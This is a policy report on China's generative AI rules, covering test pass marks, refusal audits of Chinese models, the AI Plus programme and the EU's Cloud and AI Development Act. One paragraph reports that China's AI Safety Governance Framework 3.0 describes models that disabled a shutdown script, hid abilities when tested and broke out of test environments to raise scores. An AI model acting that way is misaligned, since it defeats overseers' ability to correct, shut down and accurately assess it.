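| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Gross errors or useless answers in medicine or finance | No minimum | 20 |

Testing begins with the training data. Before collecting data from a source, such as a website, a supplier or an open dataset, the company checks a random sample. If more than 5 percent of the sample contains "illegal and unhealthy" information, meaning any of the 29 risks in the first four groups, the company may not use that source. It then filters the data it has collected. For each type of data, such as text or images, people inspect at least 4,000 items, and at least 96 percent must pass. Software checks at least a tenth of the data, and at least 98 percent of that must pass.

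For the model, the company prepares a list of at least 10,000 keywords, which it updates every week, and three banks of questions, which it updates every month. One bank has at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks, another has at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the third has at least 500 that it should answer.

The bank of questions that the model should answer must cover China's political system, beliefs, image, ethnic groups, history and heroic martyrs, as well as harmless subjects such as geography. A chatbot that avoids Chinese politics altogether would therefore fail. The government wants people to be able to ask about the political system and get an acceptable answer.

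The standard sets three pass marks for the model's output:

- At least 90 percent of the answers to 1,000 or more questions from the largest bank must contain none of the 31 risks. People check one sample and software checks another.
- The model must refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of 300 or more questions that it should refuse.
- It must refuse no more than 5 percent of a sample of 300 or more questions that it should answer.

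Suppose a company tests a new model with the smallest permitted samples. Reviewers find 940 of 1,000 answers clean (94 percent), and software finds 925 of another 1,000 clean (92.5 percent), so the model passes the first part. It also refuses enough of the forbidden questions, 288 of 300 (96 percent). But it refuses too many of the legitimate questions, 24 of 300 (8 percent), perhaps because it rejects questions that mention Tibet, even ones about rivers. The model fails because it has to meet every requirement.

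The engineers make the model less cautious. It now refuses only 12 legitimate questions, or 4 percent, but it also refuses fewer of the forbidden ones, 279 or 93 percent, and fails again. To pass, it has to refuse at least 285 forbidden questions and at most 15 legitimate ones. Making it more or less cautious across the board will not achieve both. The model has to distinguish a question about how China's legislature works from a request for slogans against it.

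A filter between the model and the user would not help the model reach the first pass mark either, because the standard defines model-generated content as the model's direct output, before any other processing. Developers therefore have a reason to train political restraint into the model itself.

A model could get every question on incitement to subversion wrong and still meet both published pass marks. If a company includes the minimum number of questions on each risk, these make up 50 of the 2,000 general questions and 20 of the 500 that the model should refuse. A model that got only these wrong would score about 97.5 percent on the first test and 96 percent on the second. The CAC seems very unlikely to approve such a model, so political control must also depend on officials who look at particular answers and on companies that guess what those officials will object to.

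### Labels, companions and agents

Since 2025 the government has extended its rules beyond what a chatbot may say to cover how people encounter AI in general. According to *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, regulations in force since September 2025 require AI-generated text, images, audio and video to carry visible or embedded identifiers. A visible label may warn a pensioner that a video of a grandchild pleading for help is synthetic. An embedded identifier can help a platform detect the video when someone uploads it again, and could help officials trace a political parody to the service that produced it.

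Another set of interim measures covers AI companions. On 10 April 2026 the CAC and four other departments issued rules for services that simulate a human personality and provide sustained emotional interaction, as Jiang reported in *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction* (2026). The law firm Latham & Watkins identifies the other four departments as the state planning commission, the industry ministry, the Ministry of Public Security and the market regulator. The rules took effect on 15 July.

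The rules on these services can protect both vulnerable users and the Communist Party. Providers may not pass records of users' conversations to third parties, and they must manage security from a service's launch until its closure, according to GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026). Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) lists emotional dependence, cybersecurity and information security among the problems behind the rules. The CAC's list of aims, reproduced in Science and Technology Daily's *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026), includes national security, public interests and the rights of citizens. The draft of December 2025 also told providers to align their services with national values, according to the blog Techdatorom (2025).

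Neither set of rules deals with AI that escapes human control, but TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published in September 2026 under the guidance of the CAC, does. The framework describes models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, hid their abilities when they detected a test, or broke out of a test environment and into real systems to improve their scores. It raises the question of whether AI that improves itself could develop faster than people can foresee or control, and it sets the goal of keeping AI under human control at all times.

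The same document calls innovation the first priority and warns that bad training data may distort a model's values and lead it to output illegal information. It also accuses "individual countries" of using export controls to cut China off from chips and software. The risk of catastrophe appears in it too, but a model of China's preferences that included only that risk would leave out most of the framework, including its concerns with growth, content control and independence.

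*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) already found concern about loss of control in the previous version of the framework, alongside what it calls the Party's "unwavering focus" on information content. The emphasis on agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, is new in version 3.0. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the law professor Wen Yuheng explains that this version is not mandatory, although regulators may use it as a benchmark.

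Before launching a public chatbot in China, a company must first get it to refuse 95 percent of forbidden questions, but none of the 31 risks in the national standard concerns a model that resists shutdown. In China National Radio's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), an official from a CAC technical centre admits to similar gaps, citing a lack of routine professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. Content control may be ahead only because China has decades of experience in deciding what the public may read, while nobody has much experience with models that resist shutdown.

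### What the CAC enforces

In September 2026 the CAC reported the results of a national campaign against the misuse of AI. According to Xinhua, authorities had removed more than 5.61 million items of content, acted against over 49,000 accounts and dealt with more than 2,400 websites and apps. The campaign targeted false information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation of real people, and content that infringes minors' rights.

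Few governments would be embarrassed to pursue the cases that the CAC publicized. They included accounts that used face- and voice-swapping tools to impersonate public figures, and platforms whose AI characters produced sexually explicit dialogue or other material harmful to children. But the CAC chose those cases itself, and the totals aren't broken down by target. Outsiders can't tell how many of the 5.61 million items were scams and how many were rumours about officials, because "false information" covers both.

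Most of this work takes place on platforms where people post AI-generated material, and much less of it inside chatbots. Still, ByteDance tightened its review of training data and output for its chatbot Doubao, as did Tencent for Yuanbao, Alibaba for Qwen and Baidu for Ernie Bot. Phone makers rechecked apps already in their stores, and officials in Beijing told platforms to improve their detection of new variants of banned material. Upgrades that help a company catch cloned voices also help it detect other material the CAC later bans.

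### What Chinese models refuse to discuss

The CAC's figures don't show how the rules affect political answers, so researchers have put political questions to the models. In the best-known audit, *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (PNAS Nexus, February 2026), Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four models from China (BaiChuan, ChatGLM, Ernie Bot and DeepSeek) and five others (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 2). The questions covered events that the government had censored on social media, events in Human Rights Watch reports, and subjects of Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked.

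The Chinese models refused 30 to 60 percent of the questions, while the other models refused 0 to 3 percent, according to a summary in CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*. When the Chinese models answered, they wrote less and made more errors. Some disputed the premise of the question, left out the main facts or made up false ones.

A company might make its model cautious for commercial or technical reasons, without pressure from the state. Pan and Xu tested this explanation with less sensitive questions and found that the gap shrank. A model that was badly trained or cautious in general would have done poorly on those questions too, so commercial and technical reasons can't fully explain the gap.

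Nine models is a small sample. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), a later audit design, handles small samples by reassigning the models' nationalities in every possible way and counting how often a gap as large as the real one appears. With four Chinese models out of nine, there are 126 possible assignments, and only one labels the four models with the highest refusal rates as Chinese. This somewhat overstates the strength of the evidence, because the five foreign models came from only two companies, three from OpenAI and two from Meta. Even so, chance is not a plausible explanation for a gap between refusal rates of 3 and 30 percent.

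The audit's age is a bigger problem. Pan and Xu wrote their questions in June 2023, before the Interim Measures took effect, and tested models that companies have since replaced several times. Their results show that Chinese models censored political answers, but are a poor guide to how often today's models do so. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) notes that Pan and Xu attribute the gap to the Interim Measures and later enforcement campaigns. But a comparison between countries can't separate the effect of those rules from the effect of older censorship laws, which also bind Chinese companies.

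*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (March 2026) looked at how models avoid a subject. Reviewers read four models' Chinese answers to 32 questions on topics sensitive to the Communist Party and found four different strategies. In one set of 64 Chinese-language answers, they classed 29 as propaganda. A study that counted only refusals would have recorded those 29 as cooperation.

One of the models, GLM-Z1 from the Chinese company Zhipu, answered all 32 questions in English in detail and with historical accuracy, including provocative ones about the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. When the researchers asked in Chinese, it refused to discuss Tiananmen, censorship or Hong Kong. The model evidently had the facts but had learned not to give them to people who write in Chinese, which suggests that the purpose is not to keep dangerous knowledge out of the world.

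Chinese models refused even the plainest factual question about what happened at Tiananmen Square, because the subject was forbidden however politely the question was worded. Ordinary safety training produces a different pattern. Microsoft's Phi-4 became more likely to refuse as the wording grew more extreme.

### Whom each rule protects

These findings help separate the parts of the system that protect China's rulers from the parts that protect everyone else. A useful check is whether elected governments have similar rules. Many restrict fraud, sexual content for children and the misuse of personal data, and *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* (Duball) describes China as the latest jurisdiction to act on companion chatbots. Regime security isn't needed to explain such rules, but it is needed to explain why a chatbot would describe the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown only in English.

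By this check, the parts that protect the regime are fairly small. Three of the 31 risks in the national standard are plainly political: subversion, harm to national security or the national image, and threats to unity and social stability. Even these don't concern only the regime, since every state guards its national security. The standard requires that these three risks account, between them, for at least 600 of the 10,000 keywords, 150 of the 2,000 general test questions and 60 of the 500 questions that a model should refuse. Most of the remaining risks concern discrimination, commerce and personal rights.

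Counting the risks understates the rules' political purpose. A company needs clearance because its service could influence public opinion, and it is tested on privacy or age discrimination only if it needs clearance. The minimum numbers of keywords required for each risk add up to 2,500. The company has to find the other 7,500 itself, and it will probably choose political ones if it fears the CAC more than it fears a copyright holder.

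Some rules can protect both the public and the government. A ban on false information protects people from investment scams, but it also lets officials suppress accurate reports that they deny. The standard requires services to warn users that repeated "illegal or unhealthy" input will lead to suspension, which could stop someone trying to make abusive images or someone who keeps asking about a banned book.

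Enforcing the consumer protection and censorship rules together also helps the government politically. The same staff, filters and filing system serve both purposes, so a company can't comply with the popular rules and resist the others. Parents who want protection from explicit chatbots have a reason to support the regulator that also removes political speech. Outside critics are wrong to describe the rules as only censorship or only consumer protection, since many of them don't censor political speech, but the political controls are the part the government is least likely to give up.

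### What the rules cost developers

The minimum testing takes little work. Under the national standard, people have to check 1,000 general answers, 300 answers to forbidden questions and 300 to legitimate ones. At two minutes each, that would take about 53 hours. Inspecting 4,000 items of text at one minute each would add about 67 hours, and each further type of data would add the same again. One person could do this for a text-only model in about three weeks, and their pay would be trivial compared with the cost of training a leading model.

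Other costs continue for as long as the service runs. The company must update its keywords weekly and its questions monthly, employ enough monitoring staff for the size of the service, and repeat its safety assessment after every important update. At least one reviewer must approve each piece of data used to train the model to behave safely. If the model runs on a phone, the phone must have its own keyword filter and keep safety logs. A large company such as Alibaba can spread these costs over many more users than a start-up can.

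The rule on data sources may burden companies more than any of this. If 6 percent of a sample from an online forum is illegal or unhealthy, the company cannot use any of the forum, including the acceptable material. Foreign news sites and open datasets are at particular risk because their writers did not have Chinese law in mind. Waiting for approval can also hurt a company whose competitors release new models every few months. The standard gives no estimate of either harm. In its introduction, CSET doubts that officials can enforce the stricter requirements, given how fiercely Chinese AI companies compete and how quickly they replace their models.

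It is harder to say whether political training makes a model less capable. GLM-Z1's English answers suggest that a developer can add the restrictions without erasing the model's underlying knowledge. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* cites research that found censorship in the weights of DeepSeek's R1 model (the numbers it learned in training) as well as in DeepSeek's online service. Neither finding measures any loss in mathematics, coding or scientific reasoning, the abilities that matter most for a lead in AI.

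The exemption for technology that does not serve the public further limits the damage to that lead. A company can train its best model, use it to design the next one and offer it to customers abroad while its Chinese chatbot waits for clearance. China's government clearly values content control enough to place real burdens on its own companies, which the two-factor model would not predict. But it has arranged the rules so that most of those burdens fall on services for the Chinese public and few on frontier research. The rules are therefore weak evidence of how much of its position in the AI race the government would give up to control what people read. They mainly hinder the spread of AI through the economy, which the government is trying to speed up with its AI Plus policy.

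## What does China give up in control to gain growth?

The first draft of China's Interim Measures, which the CAC published on 11 April 2023, would have made companies guarantee that their chatbots' answers were true. No developer could have kept that promise, because even the best language models sometimes give false answers. The final text, published three months later, requires companies only to take effective steps to improve accuracy. The same leaders and regulator were responsible for both versions, so the changes suggest which kinds of control the government would relax when they might hold back the industry.

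### From draft to final text

Sun and Zeng compared the two versions in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*. On the day the final text came out, Jia and Wang (2023) did the same in *China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known*.

| Subject | April draft | July text |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Must be true and accurate | Providers take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
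| Training data | Providers ensure that it is authentic, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers take effective measures to improve its quality |
| Illegal output | Retrain the model within three months so that it does not recur | Stop it, remove it and report it, with no three-month deadline |
| Research and internal use | No exemption | Exempt if the Chinese public gets no service |
| Users' identity | Providers must demand real names | Clause deleted |
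| Penalties | Fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, suspension or termination | Suspension, with no mention of fines or termination |
| Socialist core values | Compulsory | Compulsory |

The exemption for research and internal use probably matters most for growth, but dropping the three-month deadline also saved developers money. Asia Society's *China’s Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* explains that the deadline would have forced them to adjust models outside their normal schedule and keep supporting old ones. Dropping the fines was a smaller concession, since 100,000 yuan is about $14,000.

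Some rules became stricter. The government extended the ban on discrimination to age, occupation and health, among other things, and made users as well as companies responsible for banned content. Sun and Zeng read the final text as letting inspectors demand the training data and algorithms themselves, whereas the draft required only descriptions of them. Companies no longer had to promise that a chatbot would get facts right, but they still had to stop it from inciting subversion.

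Companies including Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime commented on the draft, as did research institutes linked to the industry ministry. Sun and Zeng think this feedback influenced the changes. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Angela Zhang (2024) puts more weight on a contest among officials. She reads the July text as a compromise after intense negotiations, in which those who wanted to develop AI prevailed over those who wanted strict controls. The CAC had issued the draft alone, but six other bodies joined it in signing the final version, including the state planning commission and the ministries for science and industry.

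The extra signatures are weak evidence by themselves. Matt Sheehan explains in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment that the CAC often publishes a first draft alone and that other ministries sometimes sign the final version. He reports "bureaucratic wrangling" in this case, but most such bargaining takes place in private.

Sheehan also says that officials habitually rush out rules and revise them once they have seen what works. The CAC may therefore never have expected to keep everything in the April draft that it gave up in July. It also regained some control afterwards by not accepting companies' filings until their models satisfied it. Even so, a growing number of services got through. Eleven companies had received approval by early September 2023, according to Sun and Zeng, and the CAC had recorded more than 1,177 registrations by early 2026, according to Harvard's D^3 Institute. Neither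 source gives the number of failed applications.

### Growth or rivalry?

The Chinese economy was in trouble when the CAC softened the rules. Angela Zhang describes a slump in consumption and production, and youth unemployment above 20 percent in June 2023, more than double its level four years earlier. A campaign against large technology companies between 2020 and 2022 had also cut their market value by more than $1 trillion. Premier Li Qiang met leading internet companies on 12 July, and the CAC published the final text the next day. Zhang argues that the government was using the rules to reassure investors and discourage regulators and courts from being harsh.

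A government that cared only about its position in the AI race would also have loosened the rules. ChatGPT had appeared in November 2022, and the United States was restricting China's access to advanced chips. One Chinese legal scholar, whom Angela Zhang quotes, was concerned with power more than jobs when he or she wrote that "the failure to develop AI is the biggest threat to our national security".

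The earlier campaign helps somewhat to separate the two motives. Rivalry with the United States was already sharp in 2020, yet the government accepted enormous losses among its leading technology companies. By 2023 the economy was much weaker, and the government wanted those companies' investors back. This suggests that growth mattered in its own right, although American chip restrictions had also tightened by then. The events of 2023 are better evidence that the government will trade some control for AI development than of why it wants that development.

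### AI Plus

Two years later China's cabinet, the State Council, made the spread of AI a national programme known as AI Plus. Its *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), published on 26 August, covers six fields.

| Field | Examples of what the government wants |
|---|---|
| Science and technology | Scientific models, faster research and product development |
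| Industry | AI in design, production, farming and services |
| Consumption | AI phones, connected cars, home robots, digital assistants |
| People's livelihoods | Teaching aids, help with diagnosis, care for the elderly |
| Governance | Public services, disaster prevention, policing, monitoring of the internet |
| Global cooperation | Open technology and help for developing countries |

The State Council wants the take-up of "new generation" smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, but it does not say how take-up will be measured. The devices include AI-powered phones, so replacing handsets could raise the figure without making any factory more productive. Still, the target suggests that the State Council puts adoption ahead of model capability, because it set no comparable figure for how capable China's best model should be.

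The five-year plan that the national legislature approved on 12 March 2026 gives AI Plus a central place. EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, lists the same six fields. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments, the economist Martin Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the previous one. Ministries and cities turn these priorities into projects. CSET's translation of a follow-up policy, *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, includes a plan to select 1,000 benchmark enterprises. The city of Liuzhou has invested 200 million yuan in the robot maker UBTECH to bring it into local car supply chains, according to Harvard's D^3 Institute.

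Greater use of AI can strengthen control as well as weaken it. As part of governance, the State Council wants AI to identify online information more precisely and deal with risks in real time. The five-year plan also includes commitments to strengthen algorithm registration and security assessment.

China has both promoted and restricted AI companions. The State Council encouraged companionship apps in 2025, and the government did so again in its five-year plan in March 2026. In April, the CAC issued restrictions on the apps but did not ban them.

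Consumers have taken up AI quickly under these rules. China Daily's *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (2026) cites an official report of September 2026 that counted more than 700 million generative AI users in June, 98 million more than in December. The most common use is asking questions, which is also where political answers matter most. Chinese authorities had also drawn up about 20 AI regulations in little over a year. A general AI law has made less progress. Geopolitechs' *China's AI law* (2025) reports that the State Council dropped the draft from its 2025 legislative plan.

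### Letting go of the weights

The government also supports open models, which are harder to control than chatbots. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone can download, run and retrain the models. Small companies can use these models instead of paying to build their own, which makes AI cheaper to spread. The State Council has encouraged universities to give students course credit for open-source work, and the five-year plan includes a goal of building open-source systems that the whole world can use.

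A company that runs a chatbot can block a new phrase within hours or suspend a user. It can't do either when someone runs a copy of the model on their own computer, and that person can train the copy to answer questions it used to refuse. Asia Society noted that the Interim Measures give open-source developers no specific guidance, even though these developers often know little about how others use their models.

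In practice, the CAC can concentrate on public services. A company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public needs the usual clearance even if it downloaded the model from someone else. Any political censorship in the weights also remains until someone removes it. Probably few people in China have the skill and hardware to do that compared with the 700 million who use AI, and a foreigner who does it causes the Party little harm inside China.

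The government therefore accepts a real loss of control, but mostly where that loss threatens the Party least. It also did not have to order companies to publish their models. In the DigiChina collection, Charles Sun calls DeepSeek's open releases a commercial bet that, when computing power is scarce, a company can give away its model and compete on efficiency. Chorzempa adds that the plan leaves companies such as Alibaba free to keep future models closed.

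### When growth costs jobs

Growth and regime security usually support each other. Angela Zhang argues that technological progress strengthens the regime's legitimacy by making the country richer and more competitive. The five-year plan puts China's national product above 140 trillion yuan and average growth in disposable income per person at 5.4 percent a year over the previous five years. It also reports sluggish demand and "considerable pressure weighing on employment and personal income growth".

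Automation could bring growth into conflict with political stability. A factory that replaces 500 workers with robots may produce more, but it leaves those workers with a grievance in a country where many young people already struggle to find work. The State Council wants to use AI to assess employment risks, steer innovation towards areas that create jobs, and use agents where labour is short or conditions are dangerous. The five-year plan adds surveys of AI's effect on employment, retraining for people who change jobs, and a better system for preventing large-scale unemployment.

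The promises on jobs are weaker than the adoption targets. In the AI Plus document, the State Council set a figure and a date for the spread of devices and agents, but no limit on the number of jobs they may replace. An official choosing between the two goals can prove success only on adoption. Angela Zhang wrote in 2024 that job losses from AI had not yet become a serious threat to stability, which helps explain why the government was content with light regulation.

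Food delivery offers a precedent for how the government might respond to public anger over automation. In 2020 a Chinese magazine described how the algorithms of two delivery companies set such short delivery times that couriers ran red lights to meet them. About six million people did this work. Sheehan recounts that the article spread widely and state media joined in the criticism. The CAC's later rules on recommendation algorithms required companies to protect workers' pay and rest. The government limited the algorithms after the public outcry but let the business continue. It could treat automation the same way, though workers who lose their jobs are harder to satisfy than couriers who keep theirs.

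### Is China racing to human-level AI?

If growth is the main goal, China may not need AGI soon. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* presents a debate between a Believer, who thinks China is racing to AGI, and a Skeptic. They discuss policymakers, laboratories and investors separately, which is sensible because the government may not share a company's ambitions.

The Skeptic's best evidence comes from official plans. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) argues that China's strategy puts long-term development first. The five-year plan encourages "actively exploring pathways towards general AI", but only in a phrase within a passage on algorithms. Johanna Costigan, also writing in the DigiChina collection, notes that the government's 2026 work report doesn't mention AGI. She adds that the Chinese term in the plan means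 "general-purpose" AI, which emphasizes range of uses more than resemblance to human intelligence.

The same plan contains evidence for the Believer. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) highlights the plan's pledge of "extraordinary measures" to support technological leadership. The government will study building ultra-large computing clusters, which could train frontier models as well as serve hospitals. The defence publisher Janes finds that the plan also prioritises AI in warfare. Chorzempa finds the plan strikingly similar to America's AI Action Plan, since both governments treat AI as a strategic contest and want to speed up development as well as adoption.

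Official plans are direct evidence of the state's priorities, because provinces, ministries and banks act on them. They show that the government wants to lead in AI and puts most of its visible effort into diffusion. They can't rule out a secret AGI programme, since no government would announce one in a five-year plan, but that possibility isn't evidence that one exists.

Evidence about companies is more mixed. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* says that most Chinese developers compete on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines. Two important exceptions are Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, and Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, who both talk about AGI. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* describes Chinese work on machines that could improve themselves until they reach human-level intelligence. This shows that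 some capable people in China want AGI and that the government lets them pursue it, but not that the government shares their schedule.

Spending is harder to interpret. Brookings reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft alone have announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026. If Chinese companies spend far less, they may want AGI less, or they may lack the chips and capital to pursue it. State-guided lending is better evidence of the government's priorities. Paul Triolo, also writing for DigiChina, reports that loans to small and medium technology firms had reached 3.63 trillion yuan by the end of 2025. Those loans support a broad technology industry and show no sign of a single push for AGI.

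American critics of China also point to distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. According to USCC's *China Bulletin* (2026), Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai face accusations of doing this on a large scale. Yilun Zhang (2026), in *Two Visions of Global Governance in the Age of AI*, replies that the technique has long been common and that American companies use it too. If the accusations are true, they show that these companies want to catch up while spending less, which would help them equally whether they aim to sell office software or build AGI.

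USCC observes that Chinese leaders have pressed companies to use domestic hardware but have not put the same pressure on their training methods. They object far more to dependence on American chips than to dependence on the outputs of American models. To keep technology at home, the state also blocked a deal between Meta and the AI company Manus, which Conventus Law takes as a sign that officials regard AI technology, data and talent linked to China as strategic assets. A government interested only in growth might have welcomed the foreign money. The decision doesn't show that China is racing to AGI, because a government that wanted independence would have blocked the deal anyway.

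It is hard to tell whether China emphasizes diffusion because it prefers it or because it has too few chips for anything else. Kendra Schaefer argues in the DigiChina collection that American export controls are pushing the government to get more out of the hardware it already has. A country short of chips would spread existing models and save computing power even if it badly wanted AGI. China also might not gain an advantage from diffusion, since CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* finds that surveys disagree about whether China or the United States is ahead in adoption.

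On balance, the public evidence supports the Skeptic's view of the state's present priorities. It is a much weaker guide to what the government would do if chips were plentiful, or if DeepSeek told it that AGI was a year away.

### The conflict test

In 2023 China's government gave up guarantees that AI output would be true, control over research and some control over open models. It kept its political content rules, even though it was anxious to revive the economy. One way to judge its priorities is whether it knowingly accepts a smaller lead in AI to protect another aim. It seems to value political control of public chatbots more than the growth it could gain by lifting that control, and to value growth more than most other kinds of control over AI. Job losses could change these priorities if they led to unrest.

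Because of the research exemption, those choices are weak evidence about the lead itself. China's use of scarce computing power is the closest thing to a sacrifice. The five-year plan aims to make computing cheaper for small and medium-sized companies, and a chip that runs their software can't train a frontier model at the same time. The pressure to use domestic chips may also slow China's best laboratories in the short run. But the plan doesn't show how much computing power the government would divert from frontier models, or whether officials consider this a loss.

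The two-factor model therefore leaves much of what China does with AI at home unexplained, because political stability and growth clearly affect its decisions there. The model has not yet been tested fairly on frontier AI. It would be better tested if China obtained enough advanced chips and still put diffusion first, or if political testing delayed an AI system that China's leaders thought they needed to stay in the race.

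## What does Europe mean by sovereignty over AI?

China's leaders press companies to use Chinese chips, but European governments depend on foreign suppliers for much more than chips, including most of the cloud computing (processing power and software rented over the internet) that AI needs. They call their response digital sovereignty. In June 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, put part of that response into a bill, the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA). The bill sets out conditions and exceptions, so it shows more than speeches do about what the Commission wants and what it would give up to get it.

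### Four aims under one name

One aim is legal authority over data. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets US authorities order a company under US jurisdiction to hand over data in a criminal case, even if the data is in Europe. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets them collect intelligence on foreigners abroad through American providers. No European court has to approve either kind of access, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026), which accompanies the bill. A Microsoft representative told the French Senate under oath that the company could not guarantee that French data would never reach US authorities.

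Security of supply is separate from data confidentiality, since a supplier can keep data secret and still cut off the service. *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act* (Propp, 2026) links Europe's fear of an American "kill switch" to February 2025, when the Trump administration sanctioned senior officials of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. The officials lost access to Visa and Mastercard payments and to services such as Amazon and Airbnb.

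Some governments also want European companies to earn more of what Europe spends on cloud and AI. They could want this even if every American supplier were reliable.

The fourth aim is to keep control of Europe's rules. The United States has increased its pressure on the EU to weaken its digital laws, according to European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). The EU has fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under one of those laws, and it could impose such fines more confidently if it did not need American suppliers.

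The Commission's Joint Research Centre defines digital sovereignty as a capacity for "strategic independence in the digital domain" that leaves Europe open to the rest of the world. Its definition covers skills, competitive markets, secure infrastructure and global influence. Almost any digital policy would fit that definition, so Europe's actual measures are a better guide to what it is trying to protect.

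### How dependent is Europe?

Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold about 70 percent of the European cloud market. European providers' share fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022 and has stayed there. SAP and Deutsche Telekom, the largest of them, have 2 percent each.

These European Commission figures cover rented infrastructure and the platforms on which customers build software. The accompanying ranking of suppliers comes from the market research firm Synergy Research Group, which compared revenues in the second quarter of 2024. The figures don't measure where data is stored or who supplies Europe's AI models.

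*EU Tech Sovereignty Package* (Blancato, 2026) reports that Europe imports more than 80 percent of its digital services, infrastructure and intellectual property, mainly from the United States. The consultancy Astères estimates that EU companies' purchases of cloud software add €264 billion a year to the American economy.

Europe is also short of data centres. The Commission expected the EU to have 12.4 gigawatts of capacity in 2025, almost 3 gigawatts less than it needed. The EU has 20 percent of the world's capacity and the United States 42 percent, although their economies are of similar size. These capacity figures are based on where data centres are located, while the market shares are based on the nationality of the company. When Amazon opens a data centre in Frankfurt, it adds to Europe's capacity and may also add to Europe's dependence on Amazon.

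### The four assurance levels

The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) centres on a scale of four "Union assurance levels" for cloud services sold to public bodies. To reach a higher level, a service must also meet the requirements of the lower ones. The full criteria are in the Commission's *Annexes to the Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The shares of public contracts are Commission estimates that Propp reports.

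| Level | Main requirements added | Check | Share of public contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The provider has a legal base in the EU. Equipment and data stay there unless the customer asks otherwise. No foreign law makes the provider report software flaws to a foreign government before anyone is known to have exploited them. | Self-assessment | About 70% |
| 2 | Staff and technical support are in the EU. Foreign owners and governments can't read customers' data, disrupt the service or make the provider apply foreign sanctions. Foreign AI systems can't train on data from the service. | Independent audit | About 20% |
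| 3 | The provider is free of foreign control, unless the Commission has approved the country concerned. Staff are EU citizens. | Independent audit | Under 10% |
| 4 | Approved countries get no exception. No foreign company or state controls how the software develops. The service has the highest grade of cybersecurity certificate. | Independent audit | About 1% |

The criteria cover software but exclude hardware at every level, so a level 4 cloud could run entirely on American chips. The US government could not shut down such a cloud through a software update, but it could stop the provider from buying more chips to expand.

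A provider applies to the authorities in the country where it has its main EU office. They have 60 days to assess the evidence, and other member states then have 60 days to object. If they cannot agree, the Commission can decide. Approval is valid throughout the EU. Because national governments enforce the system, Blancato worries that hyperscalers will win contracts in the more lenient countries.

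### Can American companies qualify?

The European subsidiaries of American companies already meet most of the level 1 requirements. They could still have trouble with the rule on software flaws, because some US laws require companies to report such flaws to the government.

Level 2 is harder to judge. Propp thinks its requirements deliberately put American providers in conflict with the CLOUD Act and US sanctions law, since a company that receives a valid order must in principle obey it. Blancato thinks the hyperscalers could qualify through "sovereign clouds" majority-owned by a European partner. Both may be right. A European partner that controls the data may be able to refuse an American order. A wholly owned subsidiary would struggle to prove that it could, and Microsoft's representative told the French Senate that the company could not guarantee it. Encryption helps less with AI than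 with storage, because a customer can encrypt stored files and keep the key, but a model normally needs the unencrypted text to summarise a document.

American companies can't reach level 3 unless the Commission approves the United States. To be approved, a country must meet six conditions, including adequate protection of personal data, an open cloud market and equal access to public contracts. It must also have no power to make providers cut off service or to impede the supply of state-of-the-art technology. The United States has an EU decision recognising its protection of commercial personal data, but Propp expects its sanctions powers to be an obstacle. Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* recounts how a leading American AI model was suddenly suspended nine days after the Commission published the bill. The suspension made the condition on technology look harder to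 meet. Britain, Japan and Switzerland, which the Commission consulted while preparing the bill, may have a better chance of approval.

European ownership doesn't guarantee independence from foreign law either. Canadian prosecutors have ordered the French company OVHcloud to supply data, and OVHcloud acknowledges that it complies with the CLOUD Act. In *Balancing sovereignty and innovation*, the law firm CMS calls tests of ownership and jurisdiction blunt and arguably ineffective. The bill partly addresses this criticism by requiring European companies, from level 2 upwards, to separate their foreign subsidiaries from the parent.

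### A hospital buys an AI assistant

Suppose a public hospital wants an AI assistant that turns recordings of consultations into medical notes. The assistant runs on a rented cloud, so the hospital has to choose a cloud at the right level.

The national government, not the hospital, sets that level. Within a year of the law entering into force, and every two years after that, each government must identify public services that use the cloud and help preserve "public order". Health is one of the sectors it must examine. For each service, it considers how sensitive the data is, what would happen if a foreign state obtained it unlawfully, and what would happen if the service stopped. The Commission writes the method for this assessment and can overrule the result.

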